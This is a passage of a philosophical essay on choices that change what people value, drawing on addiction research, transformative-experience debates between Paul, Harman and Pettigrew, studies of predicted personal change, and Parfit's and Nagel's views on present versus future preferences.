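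There is some evidence that users look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the United States fell by 34 per cent in the eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, which is hard to explain if smokers ignore distant harms. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found earlier tests of the model very fragile. They devised a new test using state cigarette taxes that had been enacted but had not yet taken effect, and found that consumption dropped before the taxes rose. But people can look ahead and still fail to do what they planned. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the model doesn't fit addicts' ambivalence or their wish for more self-control.

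### What users say about themselves

Most smokers do not approve of having become smokers. Fong and colleagues (2004), in *The Near-Universal Experience of Regret Among Smokers in Four Countries*, asked over 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia by telephone whether they agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started. Between 89.2 and 91.3 per cent agreed, depending on the country, according to the ITC Project's *Scientific Journal Articles*, a list of publications from the wider research programme. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, found a lower figure of 71.5 per cent in a nationally representative American survey from 2014.

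The question in the four-country survey is close to the comparison in the grid between a smoker's life and the life in which she never started. In most smokers' own judgment, U_Smoker(Non-smoker) is greater than U_Smoker(Smoker), so smoking fails the endorsement test. But a smoker can regret starting without deciding to stop, since quitting now means going through withdrawal. *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea* reports that 66.4 per cent of smokers in a 2020 survey intended to quit, and that regret at having started was one of eight factors linked to that intention.

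The evidence on social media is more mixed. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others while the payments lasted. It still used them for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, because reducing use had weakened the habit.

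The researchers also gave some participants, again at random, an optional tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Of these participants, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end of the experiment. App use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which makes sense only if they expected to want more screen time in future than they now thought they should have. From these results and a model of habit formation, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use.

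One result counts against Becker and Murphy's model in particular. Participants learned of the payments three weeks in advance, and a forward-looking user would have cut down at once to enter the paid period with a weaker habit. The participants correctly predicted that the payments would have lasting effects, but their early reduction was only 12 per cent of what full foresight would imply, and may have been zero.

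The 31 per cent estimate already relies on ranking the preferences of the self who plans above those of the self who consumes. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. Measuring overuse this way seems reasonable when people willingly restrict their own future use, but there is much less basis for doing so when someone never wanted a limit.

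The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Only 19 per cent thought their phones made their lives worse. A person can therefore approve of having a phone but disapprove of how much she uses it. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place in 2020, when the pandemic had increased screen time, so these proportions may not hold for everyone.

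The endorsement test works fairly well for addicts who regret their addiction, because they reject it themselves. It works less well for the minority of smokers who would start again and the phone users who wouldn't change anything. Some of them may be right about their own lives. Others may approve only because the habit has changed what they care about, and approval alone can't show which group a person belongs to.

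### An eighty-hour job, before and after burnout

Becker and Murphy say people can become addicted to work, as well as to religion, music and other people. They call an addiction harmful if past consumption lowers utility and earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Long hours can raise a person's earnings while making the rest of her life worse, so overwork may not fit neatly into either category.

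Harman mentions a choice between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a lower-paid one that leaves time for family, and supposes that you would be glad you took the second. But someone who took the first might be glad of her choice too. Her colleagues would admire stamina, more of her friends would be people from work, and she might come to find a free weekend boring.

She might also burn out. The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that a person has not successfully managed. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The organization classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

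The grid below, again with invented numbers, follows one person who takes the eighty-hour job. Every row belongs to her, at a different date.

| Judging self | Eighty-hour job | Job with family time |
|---|---|---|
| Third year, values adapted to the job | 9 | 3 |
| Sixth year, burnt out | −9 | 1 |
| Eighth year, recovered | −6 | 7 |

She should take the job if she consults her third-year self and refuse it if she consults her eighth-year self. The question of whether "her future self" would endorse the job has no single answer, because she will have several future selves even if she makes only one choice. Bykvist's simplifying assumption that each self keeps the same attitudes throughout her life hides this difficulty.

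Choosing the latest date would be arbitrary, since she might change her mind again at seventy. Her judgment in the sixth year is also suspect, because cynicism about work is part of burnout, so burnout may produce her rejection of the job much as the job produced her earlier enthusiasm. Her recovered self is better informed in one respect, since she knows what the collapse was like and her third-year self could only guess. If that knowledge is why she rejects the job, her earlier self should listen to her. But if she rejects it only because she no longer cares about success, she is just another changed self with different values.

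Not everyone who works such hours collapses, either. A newcomer might ask senior colleagues whether the job was worth it and hear that it was, but the people who burnt out have often left. Their absence makes the job look better than it is, even if everyone who stayed answers honestly.

Some people who overwork resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. They resolve every morning to leave at six but are still at their desks at ten. The endorsement test can identify their problem, as it does for the phone users who set themselves limits. It is less useful for someone who loves the hours and never burns out, but whose children hardly know her. Her values may have adapted so thoroughly that she would endorse the job whenever she was asked.

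### Disowning good work

The test can also reject a choice that was worth making, as it would for Cheragh, Pettigrew's novelist, whose standards would rise beyond what her book could meet. Suppose the book would deserve 7 out of 10, and she requires a 6 now but would require a 9 by the time she finished. The book would be as good as she had expected, and she would disown it only because she had become more demanding.

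An addict's life can get worse while her standards change to suit it. Cheragh's book can succeed by the standards she began with and still fall short of the ones she acquires. A person who avoided everything she might later disown would have a reason to avoid whatever improved her judgment. Cheragh's later verdict still has some value, since someone with higher standards may be right about the book's faults. But she could still be wrong to conclude that it wasn't worth writing, particularly if writing it taught her to see those faults.

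Pettigrew thinks such cases pose no special problem. He distinguishes thinking that one should have chosen differently from merely preferring the outcome one didn't get. Decision theorists have good reason to avoid the first, but a sound decision can lead to the second. So Cheragh could wish she had not written the book without thinking she had decided badly.

But his own method doesn't entirely protect her. It compares how much she would value having written the book, by her new standards, with how much she would value not having written it, by her old ones. If the first figure were 4 and the second 5, her rising standards would still count against the book. Whether she should write it would then depend on how much weight she gave to her present self, who thinks it would be good.

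## Can people know in advance what they will come to prefer?

The numbers in the attitude grids so far were given. A person facing a real choice has to estimate them herself, which means working out what an unfamiliar life would be like and how she would judge it by values she doesn't yet have. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't do this for some of life's biggest choices.

In "Becoming a Vampire", the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. You would gain immortality, great strength and new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink the blood of cows and chickens. Friends whose interests and views were much like yours have all become vampires. They love it and say they would never go back. But when you ask what it is like, they say a human couldn't understand.

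You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because you have no idea what life as a vampire is like. Relying on your friends is also risky, because they now judge both lives by a vampire's preferences (the vampire's row of the grid), while you still have a human's.

### Not knowing and changing

In a talk from the same year, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could learn only by having it. Her example is the durian, a pungent Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others find repulsive. A traveller who has never tried durian can't choose between it and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers, because she can't assign a value to the taste of durian. The university applicant, by contrast, knew how much she valued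 getting in.

An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about or who she takes herself to be. Trying durian doesn't do that, so the choice to try it matters little. Joining the police might change a recruit's values even if she could imagine the work quite well beforehand. Becoming a vampire would be personally transformative, and it would also be an experience she couldn't imagine beforehand. "Transformative experience" here means an experience with both features.

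Paul thinks having a first child is usually like this. For her, one of the most important parts of being a parent is the attachment to a particular child, and how that attachment feels depends on the child. You therefore learn little by picturing yourself holding a baby. Parents' preferences also often change dramatically. Another of her examples is a man who has been deaf from birth, has built much of his life around the Deaf community, and is considering a cochlear implant. He can't know what hearing is like until he hears, and hearing would affect much of how he lives.

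Ignorance and changing values cause different problems. If the chooser doesn't know what a life would be like, she can't fully evaluate her options. If the life would change her values, she may rank those options differently afterwards. Better information could help her evaluate the options, but it wouldn't settle whether she should follow her current values or her later ones.

### Choosing in order to find out

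Paul thinks people should listen to science and to their friends, but she considers the information they get this way incomplete. A person could decide whether to have a child purely from statistics about how people respond to parenthood, but Paul finds this unsatisfying because it leaves the person's own point of view out of a decision about her own life. She proposes that people instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become. A prospective parent would then ask whether she wants to find out what she would be like as a parent, rather than whether she would enjoy it.

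Paul's proposal relies on a wish the person already has, so she doesn't need to forecast anything. But curiosity alone isn't enough to distinguish a good transformation from a bad one, since taking heroin would also reveal a new self. Someone who refuses heroin because that self would probably be miserable is relying on evidence about how such lives turn out, so that evidence is still needed. The proposal is most attractive when the evidence suggests that either life would be decent.

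### Is testimony enough?

Harman denies that parenthood is as mysterious as Paul suggests. She has a sister seven years younger, toward whom she sometimes felt parental, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby and come to love the baby too. When she had her own child, the love felt much as she had imagined. She grants that nobody knows beforehand whether she will have an easy baby or suffer from postpartum depression. But this is ordinary uncertainty about which of several things will happen, and someone who has been depressed before can know a good deal about what postpartum depression would be like. Harman's own case refutes the claim that nobody can know in advance what parenthood is like, although it doesn't show how many people can.

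Harman argues that you can learn that an experience is worth having without learning what it is like. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all say it gave them an amazing experience, unlike anything they had expected, and their lives have seemed more fulfilling since. It would be rational to open the box, just as it would be rational to leave it shut if they had all said it was horrible and seemed less happy afterwards. Harman describes a woman named Cecile who can't imagine the devotion or exhaustion that parents talk about. Cecile could still decide rationally whether to have a child by asking parents and childless people what has been good and bad in their lives.

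The box convincingly answers the problem of ignorance, but it is less helpful when the experience also changes people's standards. You can see that the people who opened the box are doing well by standards you share. If vampires came to despise human friendship and considered this an improvement, you might not agree that they were flourishing. Harman warns that love can make parents glad of a choice that was bad for them. This is a reason to question what parents say, but not to ignore it.

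### Putting probabilities on one's own utilities

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how someone could calculate an expected utility without knowing what an experience is like. He imagines being offered a bet on a coin. If it lands heads he wins toast with Vegemite, which he has never tried, and if it lands tails he loses £1. He doesn't know how much he would value the toast. So he treats his own utility function as one more unknown fact about the world, like the way the coin will land. Each possible state of the world now specifies both:

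state = (heads or tails) and (my utility function is u₁, or u₂, and so on)

In each state, the toast has whatever value his utility function in that state assigns to it. He only has to judge how likely each utility function is to be his, rather than imagine the taste. He can collect evidence about those likelihoods as he would about anything else.

The same method works for parenthood. Pettigrew supposes that in a large random survey, 70 per cent of people gave being a parent a high utility and 30 per cent a low one. Someone with no other evidence could be 70 per cent confident that she would give it a high utility too. If high means 10, low means −5 and remaining childless is worth 4 (all three numbers are invented), the expected utility of becoming a parent is (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −5) = 5.5. This is more than 4, so she should become one.

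Her answer can only be as good as the survey, and real surveys can disagree sharply. *Expectations and Experiences of Patients Recently Initiated to Centre-Based Dialysis Treatment* cites a Canadian study in which 61 per cent of kidney patients regretted starting dialysis, and an American one in which only 7 per cent did. A patient who had read only one of these studies would form a very different expectation depending on which one it was. To use either figure well, patients would need to know which study's patients they resembled.

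Paul has a different objection to deciding on the basis of other people's reports. She thinks we want to choose authentically, which means assessing our preferences from our own point of view and then living with the results. To her, relying on others' reports is like obeying a moral code you have never made your own, or following a group whose values you don't share.

Pettigrew replies that the survey is evidence about the chooser herself. If she learned that the respondents' values were completely different from hers in everything else, she would stop relying on the survey, whereas someone who deferred to the majority would not. She uses her own values in the calculation, though she is unsure what they are, while a person who obeys an alien moral code uses that code's values.

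Pettigrew's reply is a good one if the person deciding lacks only knowledge of her own values. But Paul also describes someone who doesn't want children and regards being child-free as part of who they are. Suppose all the research indicates, and every parent they know agrees, that once they had a child they would think parenthood far better than their present life. They are no longer uncertain about what they would come to value. Their present self gives parenthood a low utility and their future self would give it a very high one, so if they aim for the highest future utility, they must give up the person they are now. "Their own values" could mean either set, and Pettigrew doesn't say which in his reply. He treats this as a separate problem and admits that his formal solution leaves the hard philosophical questions open.

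### Do people expect to change?

Before a person can take her future values into account, she has to realise that they will differ from her present ones. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Some participants answered questions as they expected to answer them in ten years, and others as they would have answered them ten years earlier. The researchers then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds, since both concern the decade between 30 and 40.

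The predictions consistently involved less change than the recollections. This was true in three separate samples, for personality (7,519 people), the importance people gave to basic values such as success and security (2,717), and best friends and favourite music, food, holidays and hobbies (7,130). For values and favourites, the gap was smaller among older people but remained in those over 50.

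In a further study of 170 people, those asked about their current favourite band said they would pay an average of $129 to see it play in ten years. Those asked about their favourite band from ten years earlier said they would pay an average of $80 to see it in the coming week.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the main comparison relied on people's memories of themselves rather than measured change, so older participants may have exaggerated how different they used to be. The researchers had tried to rule this out with data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between the Americans' two tests was 0.52, where a higher figure means less change. In the researchers' own study, it was 0.51 between participants' present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted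 ones. This suggested that participants remembered about the right amount of past change but predicted too little future change. However, the check compared different people taking different tests, and it didn't cover values.

Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of your five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing. The best prediction for each one is that it will stay the same, but you should still expect two of them to change. Someone who answers "the same" five times may therefore be making no mistake. The researchers had also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person in the past ten years and how much they would change in the next ten, and found the same gap. So Ellenberg's point can't explain all the results, but it weakens the one about favourites.

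People may also be partly right to think they changed more in the past than they will in the future. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected no further change, which roughly matches how those traits develop. Quoidbach and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing predictions and memories of the same decade of life. The size of the effect may also depend on culture. *The Psychologist* describes work by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura that found differences between Japanese and American adults.

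### Following the same people over time

A better test is to record people's predictions and later compare them with what happened. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did this with a long-running American survey in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. They concluded that most people had either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion.

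Much of the dispute is about how to measure errors in prediction. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, reported that people's life satisfaction ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.97 points over nine years, more than the 0.82 they had predicted, which supports Quoidbach and colleagues. But only 36 per cent of people had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. These findings are compatible because those who expected too little change were the larger of the two groups who got it wrong, but not a majority of everyone. People in their thirties, forties and fifties tended to expect more improvement than they got, and those in their seventies tended to expect more decline. This evidence bears only indirectly on preferences, because being satisfied with your life is different from wanting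 particular things from it.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured values as well as personality. It followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Participants described themselves at the start and predicted how they would describe themselves at the end. They substantially underestimated how much their answers would change, by 0.72 standard deviations on average. They also underestimated past change when looking back, which suggests that memories are less accurate than Quoidbach and colleagues had thought.

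Some of this apparent change is probably noise. A person whose values don't change will still give slightly different answers at two different times, and a measure that ignores direction counts every difference as change. Her prediction contains less of this noise because she makes it in the same sitting as her first answers. The general pattern did not hold for a ten-item personality test that was more reliable than the five-item one, so the true error may be smaller than 0.72.

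The students' most striking mistake was rarely expecting to get worse. In the year-long study, those whose scores on desirable traits fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale but dropped by 12.3. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 points and gained 13.1. If people make the same mistake about careers, someone considering an eighty-hour job may readily imagine becoming more disciplined but not colder towards her friends. The study doesn't test this directly, because the students were not predicting the effects of any particular choice.

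People may be no better at judging how people in general change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought personality traits changed less than nearly all the others. But in survey data on 166,971 people from four countries, average changes in personality were comparable to changes in income, health and life satisfaction, and often greater. This matters for Harman's and Pettigrew's replies to Paul, because someone who relies on common knowledge about how people change, without data, may start from the wrong probabilities.

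### Forgetting what craving is like

Even people who have been through an experience many times can misjudge how it will affect them. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues with 13 heroin addicts who were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Over eight weeks, the participants made real choices between money and an extra dose of buprenorphine that they would receive five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 when they chose just after a dose, and $60 when they chose just before one, while craving it. While craving, they valued an extra dose to take immediately at $75.

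The participants were offered the same dose in the $35 and $60 cases, and they would be in the same state when they received it. Only their state when they chose differed. Paul's argument depends on the chooser never having had the experience, but these participants knew craving very well and still gave it too little weight when they weren't feeling it.

*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* describes a later experiment in which patients craving opioids would pay more for foods and other goods they associated with their drug use, but not for other things they liked just as much. Craving doesn't make people want everything more, so they can't correct for it by assuming they will be needier in general. Jarrett suggests that underestimating craving may help explain why people try drugs they know to be addictive, which might also help explain why so many smokers wish they had never started.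 That is plausible, but Badger and colleagues studied only 13 people, all already addicted.

### Talking to a simulated future self

Projection bias is the assumption that a present state will last. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several reasons people mispredict their feelings. People also tend to forget how well they cope with setbacks, and so expect both misery and happiness to last longer than they do. The researchers built AI simulations of the selves that different choices might produce, to help people imagine their futures more vividly.

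The researchers recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each of whom named an important decision they were unsure about and two options they were considering. Most of the decisions concerned education, careers or moving. For each option, the system aged a photograph of the participant by 30 years, copied their voice, and used a language model to invent memories of the life that followed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with the simulated older self from one option, the selves from both, or both plus a third self from an option the system had devised. Participants talked for roughly seven to ten minutes. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

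Of the 38 participants who met both selves, 13 (34.2 per cent) changed their choice, compared with 4 of the 37 (10.8 per cent) in the control group. Meeting only one self seemed to make people more likely to choose that self's option. For example, 18.4 per cent of those who met only the self from their first option switched to it, compared with 8.1 per cent of the control group. Differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

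In the group that met three selves, 20 per cent chose the new, third option. Someone deciding between medicine and engineering, for instance, might meet an older self who is a professor of bioengineering. Only 2.7 per cent of the control group chose something other than their original two options, but nobody had suggested a third to them. A written suggestion might have worked as well as a conversation with an older self.

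Some participants changed their choice after the simulations, but that doesn't show they chose better. The simulations did no more than ordinary reflection to reduce people's sense of conflict about the decision or make them feel closer to their future selves. Participants who changed their choice also reported weaker intentions to act on it. The researchers measured these outcomes straight after the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone followed through or was glad to have done so.

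The design also limits what participants could learn about their real future preferences. The researchers designed the system to show each option turning out well, so anyone who met both selves heard from two contented people, and their contentment was no evidence for either option. Unlike Paul's vampires, who know what being a vampire is like, the simulated selves had not lived the lives they described. The system built them from what participants said about their present goals and values. They could describe a career in which those goals came true, but they were poorly suited to showing how the career might change those goals.

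The researchers describe the avatars of people's future selves as simulations, not prophecies, and want users to treat them as prompts for reflection. Still, participants who found the conversations more persuasive seemed more likely to change their minds. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self*, the researchers recognise that the avatars could be used to manipulate people, for example if someone programmed a user's future self to recommend particular investments.

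A better simulation might draw on records of how similar people's values changed after the same choice, and include lives that went badly. The researchers could check its predictions by following participants for years. But even with perfect predictions, Bykvist's philosopher would still have to decide whether to follow the preferences of her Oxford self or her Swedish self.

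## Should one set of preferences decide, and which?

The philosopher needs a reason for giving authority to whichever self she follows. Pettigrew distinguishes local utilities, which measure what a person values at a particular time, from decision utilities, the values she should use to choose. The simplest theories take decision utilities from a single source, which could be what she wants now, something she has valued all along, what she wants to want, or the objective truth about what is valuable.

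Present and future preferences can favor different choices. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is thinking of joining the police, but she could instead become a conservation officer, which would leave her values unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she now rates conservation work 6 and police work 3, but would rate police work 7 after adapting to it. If only her present values count, she should choose conservation.

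### Present preferences alone

Parfit (1984) calls the view that favours conservation the present-aim theory, and describes three versions of it in *Reasons and Persons*. On the simplest, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she has when she acts. A deliberative version uses the desires she would have at that moment if she knew the relevant facts and was thinking clearly. A critical version also excludes desires that are irrational in themselves, such as wanting to suffer great pain for no further reason, and may require others, such as concern for people in need. None gives direct weight to what she will want in twenty years, though she may well care about it now.

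Parfit's main argument for the theory concerns ideals. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If his future values count equally, he should hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. He may discount those values because he might never come to hold them, but not because he thinks them contemptible. Parfit finds this restriction indefensible. He thinks ideals are like beliefs. Someone who believes a claim can admit that she may one day stop believing it, but for now she has to treat it as true.

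Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this. If the young man knows what his later values will be and thinks they will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind. He might still wonder whether it is arrogant to trust his present values. Parfit takes this worry seriously, but argues that it is a reason for much more than prudence. A young man who doubts his own values should give equal weight to those of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, and he has no reason to single out his older self.

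The argument doesn't apply to mere tastes, but Parfit has another challenge for anyone who thinks future desires must count. From age seven to twenty-four, he most wanted to be a poet. He later lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry, and it is hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. If a desire can stop counting because it is past, it isn't obvious why a future desire should count fully before it exists.

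### The Russian nobleman

In a well-known example of Parfit's, a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and asks her to regard a husband who later begs as a corrupted self who has replaced him. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

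Parfit uses the story to ask whom the wife is committed to. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her cynical husband can't release her from it. The story also raises a difficulty for the present-aim theory. The young man has good reason to tie up the land, and the middle-aged man has equally good reason to try to get it back. Both act rationally under the theory, which provides no way to settle their dispute.

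Treating the young and middle-aged man as separate people doesn't settle the question in the young man's favour either. Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away an inheritance that only the later self will receive. The wife has probably changed a good deal in twenty years too, so by the same reasoning her promise may no longer bind her.

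### Do future reasons bind now?

Nagel thought a theory that allowed a person's present reasons to conflict with her later ones must be wrong. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argued that reasons are timeless, so someone who will have a reason to do something later has a reason to prepare for it now. On his view, a person who will need Italian next summer has a reason to start learning it now, even if she has no desire to. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, sets out the consequences Nagel found absurd in the alternative view that only present desires give reasons. On that view, a person may have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want, and may have good reason to do something she knows she will have reason to undo.

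Nagel also imagined someone with a passing desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow. It seems irrational for her to go to any trouble for a fruit that she won't want by the time she gets it. But defenders of a theory based on present desires can't ignore desires about the future, because they use such desires to explain why people save money or see a dentist. Maslen (2002), in *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon*, argues that such a theory can account for both prudence and cases like the persimmon.

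MacIntosh defends present desires by arguing that rationality limits how a person's values can change. Someone who wants a thing usually has reason to go on wanting it, because that keeps her working towards it. She should replace the desire only if this would serve the desire itself, as when a man wants to attract women but will succeed only if he stops wanting to. This removes many conflicts between a rational person's present and future values. But it also implies that the Russian's loss of his ideals was irrational, since it made the gift of land less likely. That seems too harsh on everyone whose outlook changes with age.

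Shemmer (2020) gives a better case for Nagel in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. A careless hiker jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. He might fall and spend the rest of his life disabled and cursing his younger self, but he doesn't care now. It is hard to accept that he has no reason to be careful. The philosopher David Sobel therefore proposes a transfer principle, under which anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about.

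Shemmer thinks Sobel's principle goes too far. He imagines that he will one day lose his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money, a life he considers legitimate but doesn't find attractive. The principle implies that he should already be working towards his future wealth. Sobel argues that the concerns of a person's later self are still that person's own. Shemmer replies that his birthday in ten years will also be his own, but that doesn't give him a reason to celebrate it today.

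Nagel's claim is more convincing for the hiker than for the future money-maker. The hiker would mind a broken neck without any change in his values, whereas the money-maker's concerns depend on an outlook that his present self doesn't share. Nagel saw two ways for the young man with the petition to respond. He could deny that his future values have any claim on him, or he could treat his present and future values alike as preferences under the principle "Live in the life-style of your choice" and keep open the option of becoming respectable.

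A defender of present preferences might say that the hiker does care about his future but has not noticed. Shemmer, who holds a view of this kind, thinks that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons, but that people are often wrong about what they currently care about. They can therefore have good reason to adopt a settled policy of taking the future into account, even when they feel indifferent to it.

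This reply is less helpful against the charge of parochialism. Pettigrew thinks a rational person should be able to escape her current values, but the present-aim theory allows this only if those values already favour it. Aneri would have to refuse the police job even if she would come to rate it at 100. If she wants to remain open to new ways of living, that wish counts among her present preferences. But the most parochial people have no such wish, and on this theory they have no reason to acquire it.

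### One value beneath the changes

Stigler and Becker, who think everyone shares the same stable tastes, would deny that Aneri's fundamental values change. In their account of fashion, people who stop wearing shoulder pads still want social distinction, but now get it from new clothes.

Pettigrew gives an example in which this kind of explanation works well. On Monday a friend offers to deliver either lemon sorbet or dark chocolate ice cream on Friday. Pettigrew prefers sorbet at the start of the week and chocolate at the end, so he should obviously ask for chocolate. All week he values the pleasure of eating, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Similarly, someone might prefer £10 to $10 on Monday and $10 to £10 on Friday because the exchange rate has moved, although she only ever wanted purchasing power.

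On this view, the value of a whole course of events is the sum of the unchanging good that each moment provides. If the flavour he prefers that day is worth 8 and the other is worth 5, sorbet on Monday followed by chocolate on Friday is worth 16, and the reverse order is worth 10. The view also explains a family joke. Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he didn't want to, because then he would eat it, and he hated it.

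It is harder to say what Aneri would value throughout a career in the police. Pettigrew suggests that the most natural answer is getting whatever she prefers at the time. Although her preferences still change, this answer lets us evaluate the career by measuring how well each moment fits what she wants at that moment and adding up the results.

The example of a writer named Chinara shows what is wrong with this calculation. She has planned a novel for years, and while she writes it she will care a great deal about having completed one, but she won't value the writing itself. Other writers have told her that she will probably stop caring about having written the book once it is finished. If they are right, she will never have what she wants while she wants it, and the view implies that she shouldn't begin. Yet she would spend every day working towards what she then valued most. Pettigrew thinks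 writing the novel is surely rational, even if it isn't required.

A defender could instead add up how much Chinara values the whole course of events at each moment, including the finished book, rather than how much she values what is happening to her then. This could make it rational to write the novel. But her values would now differ from one moment to the next, and the calculation would combine them. Pettigrew is happy with this version because it is a form of his own proposal, which gives weight to several selves.

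Pettigrew also objects that the view makes it too easy to remake oneself. Aneri would have to join the police however completely the job changed her, because 7 is more than 6. The view would also favour taking Heathwood's complacency pill, since anyone who took it would get much more of what they then wanted. Pettigrew doubts that someone really values a thing if she would accept any transformation to get more of whatever she came to value next. The view avoids parochialism only by giving no special weight to what a person cares about now.

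Stigler and Becker were trying to explain behaviour, and succeeding at that wouldn't answer Pettigrew. An economist might predict what heroin users do by assuming they have a constant taste for what Stigler and Becker call "euphoria", but it wouldn't follow that a person should choose a life with more euphoria. The explanation also isn't always the most plausible one, because heroin acts on the brain and could directly change what a person wants.

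### Wanting to want something else

People sometimes wish their own preferences were different. Pettigrew describes a man named Giang who values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and talks about. When his friends joke among themselves, he knows he could join in and even enjoy it, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Yet he would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, and if he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually match hers.

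Giang's wish to be less serious is a second-order preference, and it gives him a reason to see more of Gail. Pettigrew attributes a similar theory to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose paper "Big Decisions" (2006) was one of the few earlier philosophical discussions of choices that change what people value. On this approach, a person who doesn't want children but wishes she did should have them if she expects to prefer being a parent once she is one.

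The theory can take the form of a weighted sum. Suppose that Giang's present values give an evening with Gail 2 and an evening with a serious book 8, while the values he would like to have give them 9 and 5. If he puts a weight of 0.3 on his present values and 0.7 on the ones he would like to have, the results are:

Gail: (0.3 × 2) + (0.7 × 9) = 6.9

Book: (0.3 × 8) + (0.7 × 5) = 5.9

So Giang should spend the evening with Gail, although his present values alone favour the book. This theory is an attractive middle position between the previous two. It lets Giang go beyond his current values, but only in a direction he already approves of, and a promise that he would like the result would not be enough to justify taking a complacency pill.

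The question is harder when second-order preferences change too. Someone might prefer to be childless and be glad of that preference, but know that as a parent she would prefer parenthood and be just as glad of that. Her second-order preferences reproduce the original conflict, as they do for the willing addict. Someone else might disapprove of his own preferences in either life. While childless, he might wish that he wanted children, and then, as a parent who wanted his child, wish that he preferred to be childless.

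People sometimes have third-order preferences, and one could appeal to those. Pettigrew imagines someone who wishes he preferred Handel to a television talent show, but hates himself for this snobbery and would rather be at peace with his tastes. But third-order preferences can change too, and hardly anyone has preferences much above that level. Someone who keeps appealing to higher levels is therefore more likely to run out of preferences than to settle which of them should decide.

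The snob's case also suggests that second-order preferences may not deserve priority even when they are stable. Pettigrew compares Giang's conflict to that of someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. She has to give up one of these opinions, but it could be either. Giang could likewise resolve his conflict by deciding that there is nothing wrong with being serious. Reflection might expose a real flaw in his preferences, such as preferring one film to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But if they have no such flaw, Pettigrew sees no neutral standard by which changing them to fit his second-order preferences would improve them.

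### One correct set of values

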